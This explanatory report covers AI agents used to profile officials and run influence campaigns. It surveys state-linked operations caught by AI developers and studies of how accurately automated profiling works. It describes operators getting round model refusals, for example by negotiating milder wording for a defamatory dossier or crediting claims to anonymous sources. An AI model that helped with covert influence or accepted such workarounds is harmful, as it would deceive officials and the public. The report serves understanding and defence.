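# Risks from autonomous AI agents that profile officials and plan influence campaigns

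## What is an AI influence campaign aimed at officials?

An AI influence campaign aimed at officials is an organised attempt to change a public decision in which software built on a language model handles many of the tasks. The software researches the decision-makers, works out whose advice they listen to, proposes a plan for winning them over, drafts the messages and, in some set-ups, sends them. The officials may be legislators, ministers, regulators, judges or international civil servants, or their staff.

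Nearly every part of these campaigns predates AI. Lobbyists kept notes on legislators long before computers, and governments have run front organisations for at least as long. An AI agent can now do the reading, note-keeping and drafting quickly and cheaply, for a client that may be a charity or a foreign intelligence service.

### Agents and chatbots

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or email, to work towards a goal over many steps on its own. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes how this works. A person writes a task in ordinary language. A control program called the harness passes the task to the model with a record of the steps so far, and the model names the next tool to use. The harness runs that tool, adds the result to the record, and sends the task and updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model marks the task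 as complete.

A plain chatbot answers a prompt and then stops. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, distinguishes it from an agent by its lack of both tools and lasting memory. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives an example from finance: a language model can explain an investment strategy, while an agent can place the trades. A comparable political example would be a chatbot that explains how committees work and an agent that looks up the members of a particular committee, reads their speeches and writes to their offices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, says the difference matters for safety because chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, while an agent can do harm directly.

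How much an agent does without supervision depends more on its configuration than on its tools. Many consumer products stop to ask for permission. Muse, a personal agent described in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), pursues long-running goals through a browser and connected apps but asks before it sends a message or buys anything. By contrast, *ASTELD* rates OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as capable of level four on a five-level autonomy scale, which means breaking down a complex goal and carrying it out from end to end.

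### The five steps of a campaign

Lobbying means trying to influence a public decision, either by contacting the people who make it (inside lobbying) or by stirring up public pressure (outside lobbying). Both kinds are legitimate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies, says so in its *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), reasoning that outsiders give officials data and points of view they would otherwise lack. The recommendation's definition of lobbying covers approaches to officials and appeals to the media or a wider audience, if they aim to promote someone's interests in a public decision.

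In a hypothetical case, a parliamentary committee is considering a bill to ban imports of a metal from mines that poison rivers. A small environmental charity supports the bill and has an AI agent to help.

1. Choose the decision and the people who control it. The charity wants a law, but what matters this month is whether the committee's chair schedules a vote before the summer recess. From the committee's rules and timetable the agent produces a short list: the chair, two undecided members and the chair's adviser on trade.
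2. Profile them. Profiling is collecting and inferring facts about a named person, such as views, habits, contacts and weaknesses. For the chair the agent gathers votes, speeches, interviews and past remarks on rivers and on trade.
3. Map who influences them. The candidates include staff, party leaders, donors, local employers, former colleagues and trusted experts. An anglers' club in the chair's constituency may count for more than a national petition.
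4. Plan messages and messengers. The charity has to settle which argument to make, who should make it, in what form and when.
5. Deliver and adjust. The charity sends the letter, holds the meeting or places the article, then watches for a reaction (a new phrase in a speech, a postponed vote) and revises the plan.

A good lobbying firm already does all five. Research on lobbying finds that policy seldom changes, so a campaign can do all five well and still have no effect on it.

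### Where the worry came from

Two texts from January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, set out most of the present debate. One, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023), reports an experiment that tested whether a model could do two of a lobbyist's routine tasks, finding bills that matter to a client and writing to their sponsors. The model received the title, summary and subjects of a bill in the US Congress, and a company's description of its business from its annual filing. It had to judge whether the bill was relevant to the company, explain why and give a confidence score. If it found the bill relevant, it drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes.

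OpenAI's newest model was right on 75.1% of the 485 test cases. Answering "not relevant" every time would have scored 70.9%, so the model got about 20 more cases right than that. Its predecessor scored only 52.2%, and Nay put more weight on the improvement between the two models than on the newer model's score.

The letters were weaker still at first. When writing for a drug company about a bill that would let the government negotiate drug prices, the model warmly supported the bill. The draft resembled a lobbyist's work only after Nay reminded the model that the company sought profit and disliked regulation, and told it to present the company's requests as serving broader aims. Nay concluded that AI could not yet come close to doing most of a lobbyist's job. The model also wasn't an agent in the sense used here, because it followed a fixed sequence, ran no searches and did not choose what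 to do next.

The other text was an argument by Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, and Nathan Sanders, published in the New York Times and on Schneier on Security as *AI and Political Lobbying*. They noted that floods of fake comments were already familiar, since bots had apparently sent at least a million to the US telecoms regulator about its internet rules in the late 2010s. They worried more about targeting than volume. A system that understood political networks could look for "the weakest points in the policymaking system". It might pick out a member of Congress who has sway with the leadership but too low a profile to attract many lobbyists, identify the interest group that most affects that member's positions, and tailor a message or even a donation to that group. Schneier and Sanders proposed these steps, which are the first four in the list above, before any product could carry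 them out.

Schneier and Sanders also saw limits, because lobbying still needs insiders who can meet officials in person and money that humans would have to supply. They thought cheap strategic advice could help people who cannot afford a lobbyist, but expected the already powerful to gain most. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) leaves open whether agents will amplify the influence of elites or widen participation.

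### The ordinary version today

Commercial software now does part of what was speculative in 2023. Quorum, a company that sells tools to government-affairs teams, includes a set of agents in its subscription. One scans every bill, ranks it by relevance to the client and suggests a position, which is close to the task Nay set. Another connects to the user's calendar and sends a brief on the morning of each meeting with an elected official. The brief covers the official's recent legislative activity and statements, along with the client's own history of contacts and campaign contributions. A third agent turns a press release or bill summary into a ready-made letter-writing campaign for supporters, and a fourth files the notes after a meeting.

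The fifth product monitors a company's news pages and drafts an email to legislative staff whenever something new appears. According to Quorum's *Most Announcements Never Reach the Hill. The Policy Comms Agent Changes That* (2026), the customer sets the list of recipients, and a person reviews and sends every message. Together, these products handle at least part of four of the five steps. Quorum lists no agent for the remaining step, mapping who has influence over an official.

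Working lobbyists describe something similar, with less enthusiasm. Cnockaert (2026) interviewed several in Canada for *AI in lobbying*. One used AI mainly for research, such as summarising what a politician had said on an issue over time, and stressed the need to triple-check the output. Another, Rob LeForte, who runs the firm First Lake Solutions, said that much about members of parliament, and especially about their staff, never appears online, and that lobbyists learn it over coffee and at receptions. If LeForte is right, profiles built from public sources will be thinnest on the advisers who often matter most. Lobbyists depend on human contact for their living, so their views call for some caution, but they are still worth considering.

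### Three tests for telling advocacy from abuse

Honest and dishonest campaigns use the same technique, but three tests capture most of the difference between them: whether the campaign discloses its sponsor, whether its content is true, and whether it obtained its personal data fairly. The OECD identifies hidden origin and deceptive evidence, which fail the first two tests, as routes to undue influence. It also lists privacy and data protection among the rights at stake.

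A campaign that fails either of the first two tests is an influence operation, meaning an organised effort to change opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind it or deceiving its targets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar definition in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

The law requires less disclosure than the test does. The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 61% of member countries define lobbying in law and 67% keep a public register. But of the 29 countries with a working register, inside and outside the OECD, only 12 make lobbyists name the bill or rule they are trying to change. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reports that US federal lobbying filings largely leave out paid grassroots mobilisation and public relations, so a sponsor can stay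 hidden without breaking the law.

Disclosing the sponsor is also separate from disclosing that the sender is AI. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not, by default, tell the people they deal with that they are AI. If the charity's agent writes an email and signs it with the charity's name, the email still passes the test, even if the adviser who reads it thinks a person wrote it.

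The test of truth applies to facts and identities, not motives. Nay's improved letter gave public-spirited reasons for changes meant to raise a company's profits, as lobbyists had done well before 2023. A reader can discount such a letter because it carries the company's name. False evidence fails the test, and so does careless use of a tool that can produce false information. Canada's Lobbying Commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told Cnockaert that lobbyists who use AI must act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead.

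Astroturfing means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens, so it fails on both disclosure and truth. Anthropic found a clear example in Kenya, where one operator used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and instructed it to make them look like grassroots comment. Many of the posts praised a cabinet minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Asking real supporters to send a letter under their own names is a form of outside lobbying rather than astroturfing, even when a professional wrote the template.

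Fair collection of personal data is the hardest of the three to apply. It is fair to collect an official's votes, speeches and declared interests, which are open to public inspection, and clearly unfair to use a stolen mailbox. Anthropic describes a lone hacker who loaded tens of millions of records, including national health identifiers and data from justice-system breaches, into a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement. Inference falls between fair and unfair collection, because an agent combines details that are each public into a guess about someone's health, debts or marriage.

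The company's rules forbid "non-consensual surveillance and profiling", but lobbyists prepare briefs on legislators before meeting them, without the legislators' consent, so consent cannot be the only standard for profiling officials. Distinguishing officials' public conduct from their private lives is more workable, though reasonable people will draw that line in different places.

### Two sponsors, one request

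In this example, the charity's opponent is a foreign government that owns the mines and wants the bill to die in committee. It works through a consultancy that will not name its client. A consultant asks an agent for a briefing on the committee's chair, covering the chair's voting record, public statements on trade and rivers, close advisers, respected local groups, and arguments likely to persuade the chair. The charity's policy officer has asked another agent for the same briefing, possibly in the same words. Both agents read the same public pages and return much the same document.

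After that, the two campaigns differ. The charity writes under its own name, attaches its water tests and asks for a meeting. The consultancy sets up an association that claims to represent worried metalworkers but has no members, circulates a study with invented job losses and buys a copy of the chair's leaked emails. The consultancy had a hidden sponsor from the start, but nothing in its request for a briefing showed this. Real operations also profile officials. In one directed by the UAE, the operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament.

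An AI developer that allowed every briefing on a legislator would help the consultancy, but refusing them all would turn away the charity, journalists, students and voters. Anthropic notes that it may see an operation while its operators are still building it, whereas a social media company usually sees one only after the content is circulating. That early view helps when operators state their purpose, as the Kenyan one did, but a developer can infer much less from a request for a briefing alone.

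## Who has already used AI to target officials?

Governments and firms that work for them have used AI to compile files on legislators, UN experts and opposition politicians, and to write material meant to sway or discredit them. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which look for misuse of their own models and ban the accounts they catch. The main exception is a leak of internal files from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. No public case yet shows an official changing a decision because of such a campaign.

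### The operation linked to the UAE

The fullest account of a campaign against officials is Anthropic's case study of an operation it calls GTG-84002, in its September 2026 threat report. A single operator used Claude for a long campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has banned, and against critics of the UAE's conduct in Sudan's civil war. Anthropic attributes the operation, with high confidence, to UAE government officials. The operator's standing instructions, which Claude received in each of hundreds of sessions, named senior UAE officials as the intended readers of the work.

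The operator ran five lines of activity at once, and three of them concerned officials. One was the set of personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Another was a set of dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE over Sudan. The UN Human Rights Council appoints these independent experts to investigate a country or a subject.

The third was testimony. Claude wrote complete speeches for two people to give at the Council's 62nd session, leaving the UAE out of both because of the operator's restrictions. The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation so that the Council would mistake material serving one party to the war for testimony from independent local witnesses.

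The operator also paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts to generate publicity. To make the operation look legitimate, the operator set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for the state. People supplied the money and set the mission and political doctrine, which Claude turned into briefings, profiles, reports and speeches.

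Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its summary of trends lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" among the things the company observed. But in the case study, Anthropic writes that it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences. Perhaps someone spoke and Anthropic could not match the words to Claude's draft, but the company does not explain the difference. It also does not name the two speakers, so the claim is hard to check against the Council's records. It is safer to conclude that the speeches were written but that nobody has proved they were delivered. Anthropic reports that there were files on the 18 parliamentarians, but it does not report anything that followed from them, such as a letter, a meeting or a changed vote.

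### GoLaxy's files on Congress

GoLaxy seems to have profiled far more politicians than the UAE's operator did, but there is even less evidence of what the profiles were for. The company is based in Beijing and grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. In April 2025 a contact sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of its internal documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, then brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was sceptical at first. Vanderbilt has since published the archive so that others can examine the evidence, according to Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

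In one document, GoLaxy claims to have profiled 117 current and former members of the US Congress. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the company also tracked more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump. All the members of Congress listed were Republicans, though the newspaper thought GoLaxy had probably collected data on Democrats too. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* describes all 117 as sitting members, whereas the Times includes former members.

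The documents do not show how detailed the profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States. Lobbyists keep similar notes, so a list of 117 people and their positions on China would not be sinister in itself.

GoLaxy denied that it was building a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, and denied doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. It said that it was independent of the government and that its products relied mainly on open sources, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". After the newspaper asked for comment, Goldstein watched GoLaxy remove references to its national security work from its website.

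The documents contradict the denial on Hong Kong. They describe GoLaxy identifying about 180,000 Twitter accounts there and pushing messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. In December 2023, shortly before Taiwan's election, the company recommended messages that could exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. The party Beijing opposed stayed in power but in a weaker position, and former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort contributed to that.

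Goldstein and Benson called AI propaganda of this kind operational and sophisticated. Ohlberg (2026) was more skeptical in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund that compared the leaked files with procurement records and other Chinese companies' websites. GoLaxy is one of many firms that sell opinion monitoring to Chinese party and government bodies, mostly for domestic use. Its fully autonomous systems seemed to be largely in testing, and human operators still did much of the work across the industry. The company had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook and was short of money.

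Ohlberg's reading is more convincing, because several of GoLaxy's boldest claims describe what its product could do for a customer, and companies tend to describe their products at their best. But most of the files with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are poor evidence of what GoLaxy can or can't do now.

A Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic tracked in 2026 went well beyond open sources, using Claude to build and run much of its hacking. The group took over WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations in bulk, with at least two former senior Ukrainian officials among the targets. It also stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Anthropic does not report an influence campaign built on this material, but an official's private messages would be far more useful for planning one than a voting record.

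### Plans, dossiers and forgeries

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the request, which is the clearest published example of someone asking a model to plan a campaign against a named politician.

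The user's draft had six parts. Five were public messaging: hostile comments about Takaichi, discontent over the cost of living, accusations of far-right leanings, anger at American tariffs, and praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. In the other, fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents of Japan would send other politicians complaints about Takaichi's stance on immigration.

ChatGPT refused to help, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several sites, beside memes about Takaichi. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts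 within days. OpenAI does not report whether anyone sent the emails to politicians.

The status reports also described the organisation behind the campaign, a large bureaucracy that existed before it began using AI. It had 300 operators in one province alone and similar teams in others. AI was one of the tools these operators used for monitoring, profiling, translation and paperwork. The user also mentioned Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor them.

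A smaller Russian outfit also used ChatGPT. One user, connected to a pro-war media brand called Rybar, asked it to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would use local agents and hold large public events. The same user sketched campaigns for particular African countries, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the plans.

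Anthropic traced an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, GTG-84005, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm that sold access to it. The firm used Claude to build a system for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and software to run about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site. It also used Claude to fabricate intelligence dossiers that made false allegations against an opposition politician and several civil society groups.

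Claude objected to some of this work and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building. Officials can be customers of such a platform as well as its targets. The operators asked for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they won it.

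In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic linked to the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group, kept updated records on opposition politicians. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

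The operators of three Iranian accounts, which Anthropic groups as GTG-34001, worked in or for three state propaganda institutions. They used Claude mainly to write campaign plans, manuals, persona systems and planning papers with official branding. Claude also produced target databases that named international officials and Iranian opposition figures. Anthropic does not say who the officials were or whether anyone approached them.

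The Iranian operators also made false claims and attributed them to American think tanks such as RAND and Brookings, whose work policymakers read. But the channels that Anthropic identifies as carrying the material were sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and served a Persian-speaking audience in Iran.

### From a file to a conversation

Few published cases show anyone acting on a profile of an official. In one attempt that OpenAI found, a group of accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to draft emails to state-level officials and policy analysts in the United States, in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy called Nimbus Hub. The emails offered well-paid advisory work, praised the recipient's record in public service and tried to move the conversation to a video call. OpenAI compared this to the way foreign intelligence services approach recruits. It could not tell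 whether anyone had sent the emails, and saw no evidence of a reply.

OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) had already described accounts, also probably Chinese, that wrote to people on behalf of invented geopolitical firms. Western security services have warned for years about sham consultancies that court government employees.

Anthropic has published a case in which the targets did answer. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units of the new Syrian army. Claude sorted material from monitored chat groups into profiles that flagged people who were under financial strain or separated from their families. It scored candidates by how approachable they seemed, drafted messages in the local dialect, and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the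 operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator wanted to buy information about armed groups, which is espionage rather than lobbying, but most of the steps would be the same if the target were a legislator's aide.

In GTG-84006, people connected to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, used a shared AI agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts on Telegram, a messaging app, and then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that AI was helping to write the replies. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to produce psychological dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran.

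As far as Anthropic reports, none of those people was an official. The case is relevant because lobbyists work hard to find the right messenger. A message impersonating a trusted former colleague would reach an official who deletes mail from strangers, and the Iranian case suggests that an AI can imitate a person if it has enough of their public writing.

### Fake institutes and fake experts

Some operators set up an institution to win the trust of officials and journalists. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with an address in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some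 with the wrong author's name.

ChatGPT was a minor part of this. Operators in Russia used it to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles, reply to real writers on Substack, and make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles or country reports. Most of the posts had few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish what they knew.

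OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that used the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Center's local employees did genuine research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

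They mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also describes operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses. An Iranian operation exposed at the same time placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

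One Russian operation published 53 articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that Godsin existed. The ChatGPT user behind the operation also wrote an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and stated that the purpose was to antagonise President Trump's team. This is one of the few published cases in which an operator wrote for a handful of officials.

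Chinese operators have also tried to influence American policy without singling out officials. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts. One, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), wrote social media content opposing data centre construction in the United States. The other produced comments and cartoons about tariffs and technology policy. It also sought help designing systems to monitor social media, according to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026).

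### How far the campaigns spread

Both developers rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories, based on where content has visibly travelled:

1. One community on one platform.
2. One community on several platforms, or several communities on one.
3. Several communities on several social media platforms.
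4. Mainstream media repeat the content.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The operations described so far mostly sit in the lower half.

| Operation | Rated by | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising a cabinet minister | Anthropic | 1 |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | 2 |
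| Cloned Iranian activist and related accounts | Anthropic | 2 |
| UAE-linked operation | Anthropic | 3 |
| Iranian state institutions | Anthropic | 3 |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | 3 (lower end) |
| Rybar | OpenAI | 3 (top end) |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | OpenAI | 4 (lower end) |
| Central African radio campaign | Anthropic | 4 |
| Social Research Center, Latin America | Bot Mutiny, reporting OpenAI's rating | 5 |

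The Social Research Center was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. None of the ten operations reached Category Six, the only category that covers effects on policy.

The higher ratings have more to do with distribution than with AI. A radio station broadcast the Central African material daily, and established news sites carried the Godsin articles. OpenAI found an almost controlled comparison in the Rybar case, where one prompt produced seven tweets and six accounts each posted one of them. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest real reach came through state media.

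That is reassuring about propaganda aimed at the general public, but less so about campaigns aimed at officials. A campaign against a committee chair needs to reach only the chair and perhaps two advisers. If the UAE's operator had put a misleading dossier in front of the right parliamentarian, the scale would not have registered it unless a visible policy response followed. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* says that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits poorly where wide exposure is unnecessary. It quotes Anthropic's April 2025 remark that operations built on relationships call for other measures as well. So a campaign rated Category Two or Three did not spread widely in public, but it may still have influenced an official in private.

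### What developers can and cannot see

In all these cases people chose the goal. The UAE's operator wrote the doctrine, the Kenyan operator decided on the political message before opening Claude, and a committee approved the Iranian exiles' content. Producing content was the most automated step. The exiles' shared agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session, and a lone operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude generate fake news in fixed batches. These cases offer no evidence on whether an agent might pick a human target unprompted.

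It is also hard to tell how much difference AI made. Anthropic argues that the Iranian institutions would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office to produce their plans and manuals. That is plausible for the paperwork, but AI's effect on results is less clear. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told the news site Nextgov/FCW, in remarks quoted by Defense One, that AI can augment influence operations but that it "remains unclear whether it increases their impact". The Chinese campaign against Takaichi had hundreds of staff and still attracted almost no viewers.

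Each developer sees only what happens on its own models. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user came back to have a report edited. A more careful operator would have left no trace after the refusal. Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines never appear in this kind of reporting. Anthropic also can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, so it depends on public sources and on what other companies share. It chose its published cases because they were notable and states that they are not typical misuse, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how common such campaigns are.

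The operators who get caught may also be the more careless ones. The Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to conceal themselves but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. More disciplined services may be doing the same things undetected. It is equally possible that the published cases make these operations look more capable than they are, since much of the detail comes from people reporting to a boss or a client. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views that Anthropic could not verify, and the Russian operators in Latin America had a strong incentive to tell their superior that the work was going well.

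Outside confirmation varies from case to case. The research group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI supplied the lead for the Kenyan operation. Anthropic found the UAE case through its own investigation, and its report cites no outside confirmation of the link to UAE officials.

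## How much can an agent learn about one person?

An agent that starts with a name and an employer can collect dozens of mostly correct facts about someone who is active online, in minutes and for a few dollars at most. Researchers have measured this on academics, security professionals, volunteers and celebrities. No study set out to test officials, so applying the results to a legislator or a ministerial adviser takes some guesswork.

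### How automated profiling works

To profile one person, an agent collects public traces, decides which of them belong to the same person, infers what nobody has stated, and assigns a confidence level to each inference.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a system that collects information about a person in repeated rounds. It searches the web, reads the result snippets, opens only the pages that look relevant and new, and uses what it finds to choose the next search. If it finds that the person has a computer science degree, for example, it can look for code they have published. After each round, the system adds, corrects or deletes entries in the profile. Deleting matters because old pages survive in caches and archives long after someone has changed jobs. Even so, such systems can keep stale facts. When Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, showed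 14 people the profiles their software had built of them, four complained of outdated content.

Matching traces to a person is difficult because many people share a name. A username reused across sites, or a link from a personal page to a social media account, can connect traces. Without such a clue, the agent may choose the wrong person. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives an example from customer service. When two records matched a request but the lookup showed only one, many agents acted on that record, and some changed the wrong customer's account. A search engine that ranks a famous namesake first could mislead a profiling agent in the same way, though the paper's experiments did not cover that.

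Language models differ most from older software in their ability to make inferences. The older software mainly picked out names, dates and addresses. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that a model could infer personal attributes from ordinary posts. In one of their examples, which Chen and colleagues repeat, the writer complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work and about the price of a bra in size 34D, and remembers watching Twin Peaks after school. A model can infer that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 living in Melbourne, where hook turns are a local peculiarity, even though the post never states her sex, age or location.

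Staab's method gave the model all of a person's text at once and asked it to choose among fixed options. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that splits the job among four agents. It reads about ten posts at a time, and one agent checks the others' findings for contradictions. On 300 invented users, with both methods running on GPT-4, AutoProfiler got 95% of occupations right, compared with 74% for Staab's method, and 81% of ages, compared with 69%.

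A model can also fill a gap in its information with a false detail. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists. The models got between 2.5% and 37% of them wrong when they answered from memory, and between zero and 3.4% wrong when the prompt included the scientists' profiles. An agent that reads its sources is therefore much less prone to error than one that relies on memory, but a user who sees only the finished profile may not know whether a given line came from a source or from the model's memory.

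AutoProfiler gives each inference a confidence score from 1 to 5, along with the evidence for it, so that the operator can discard the doubtful ones. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of its inferences about Reddit users and found no errors among those that scored 4 or 5, about 98% of the total. Du and colleagues had no record of the users' real attributes, so the checkers could judge whether the posts supported an inference but not whether it was true.

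### Small errors add up

Errors do more damage when one inference rests on another. In the mining bill example, an agent might reason in four steps about the committee chair's trade adviser: an account on a fishing forum belongs to the adviser, the account's owner belongs to the anglers' club in the chair's constituency, the membership is current, and the adviser would therefore listen to the club's secretary.

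If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A plan built on the conclusion would contain at least one mistake about a third of the time. For the whole chain to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 97.4% of the time.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. If the forum account belongs to a namesake, the club and the membership are the namesake's too. When errors cluster, the chance of a fully correct chain is higher than 66%, up to 90% if all four steps always fail together. But a chain that fails is then wrong throughout, and the mistake is hard to notice because the false details are consistent with each other. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces failures of this kind in agents on long research tasks, where a false claim or a badly planned search leads to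 a wrong conclusion.

### What the profiling tests measured

The three main studies used different people, sources and checkers, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

| Study | People profiled | Result | Who checked | Time and cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first test | 30 computer scientists | About 96 facts, 93% correct | The researchers | 21 minutes, under $3 |
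| Chen and colleagues, second test | 30 volunteers | About 68 facts, 92% correct | The volunteers | 6 minutes |
| Casoria and Romano | 14 cybersecurity professionals | 98% of extracted facts correct; inferences rated 4.73 out of 5 | The participants | 8 minutes, $0.16 |
| Du and colleagues | The 100 most-followed people on Twitter | 86% of attributes correct | A second copy of GPT-4 | 30 seconds, $0.59 |

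The first test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to what a campaign would do. The system received only the name and main affiliation of each researcher, all of whom had consented. Three doctoral students did the same job by hand and averaged 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The system found about six times as many facts when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but roughly seven in each profile were wrong. It found slightly more when it ran on GPT-4.1, with about 21 errors per profile.

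The paper's abstract reports over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but these figures combine two runs. The price is from the Gemini run, which took 21 minutes. The GPT-4o run took about five minutes and was nearly as accurate, but the model refused 30% of the requests. Either way, profiling is cheap. The number of facts is a poor guide to a profile's usefulness, because the most common facts were accomplishments and online accounts, and a lobbyist learns little from each additional award.

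Ordinary products did worse on the same 30 people. GPT-4o with web search found about eight facts per person, and 71% of them were right. Meta AI's research agent listed 18 per person, and fewer than 1% of them were right. In the second test, volunteers of varied ages and occupations confirmed 92% of the facts in their own profiles but only 70% of the web addresses.

Casoria and Romano gave their software the narrower task of reading each participant's LinkedIn and Facebook pages through a logged-in account. It extracted 711 items correctly, got 15 wrong and missed 25. It also inferred things like communication style, career direction and level of access at work, which is harder than copying a job title from LinkedIn. Participants rated these inferences highly, but people tend to accept flattering descriptions of themselves, and a trait such as "technical sophistication" is easy to describe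 in flattering terms.

In a harder test in the same study, participants ranked four ways of approaching them. The software predicted their first choice 52% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. This result does not show whether a message built on such a profile would persuade anyone.

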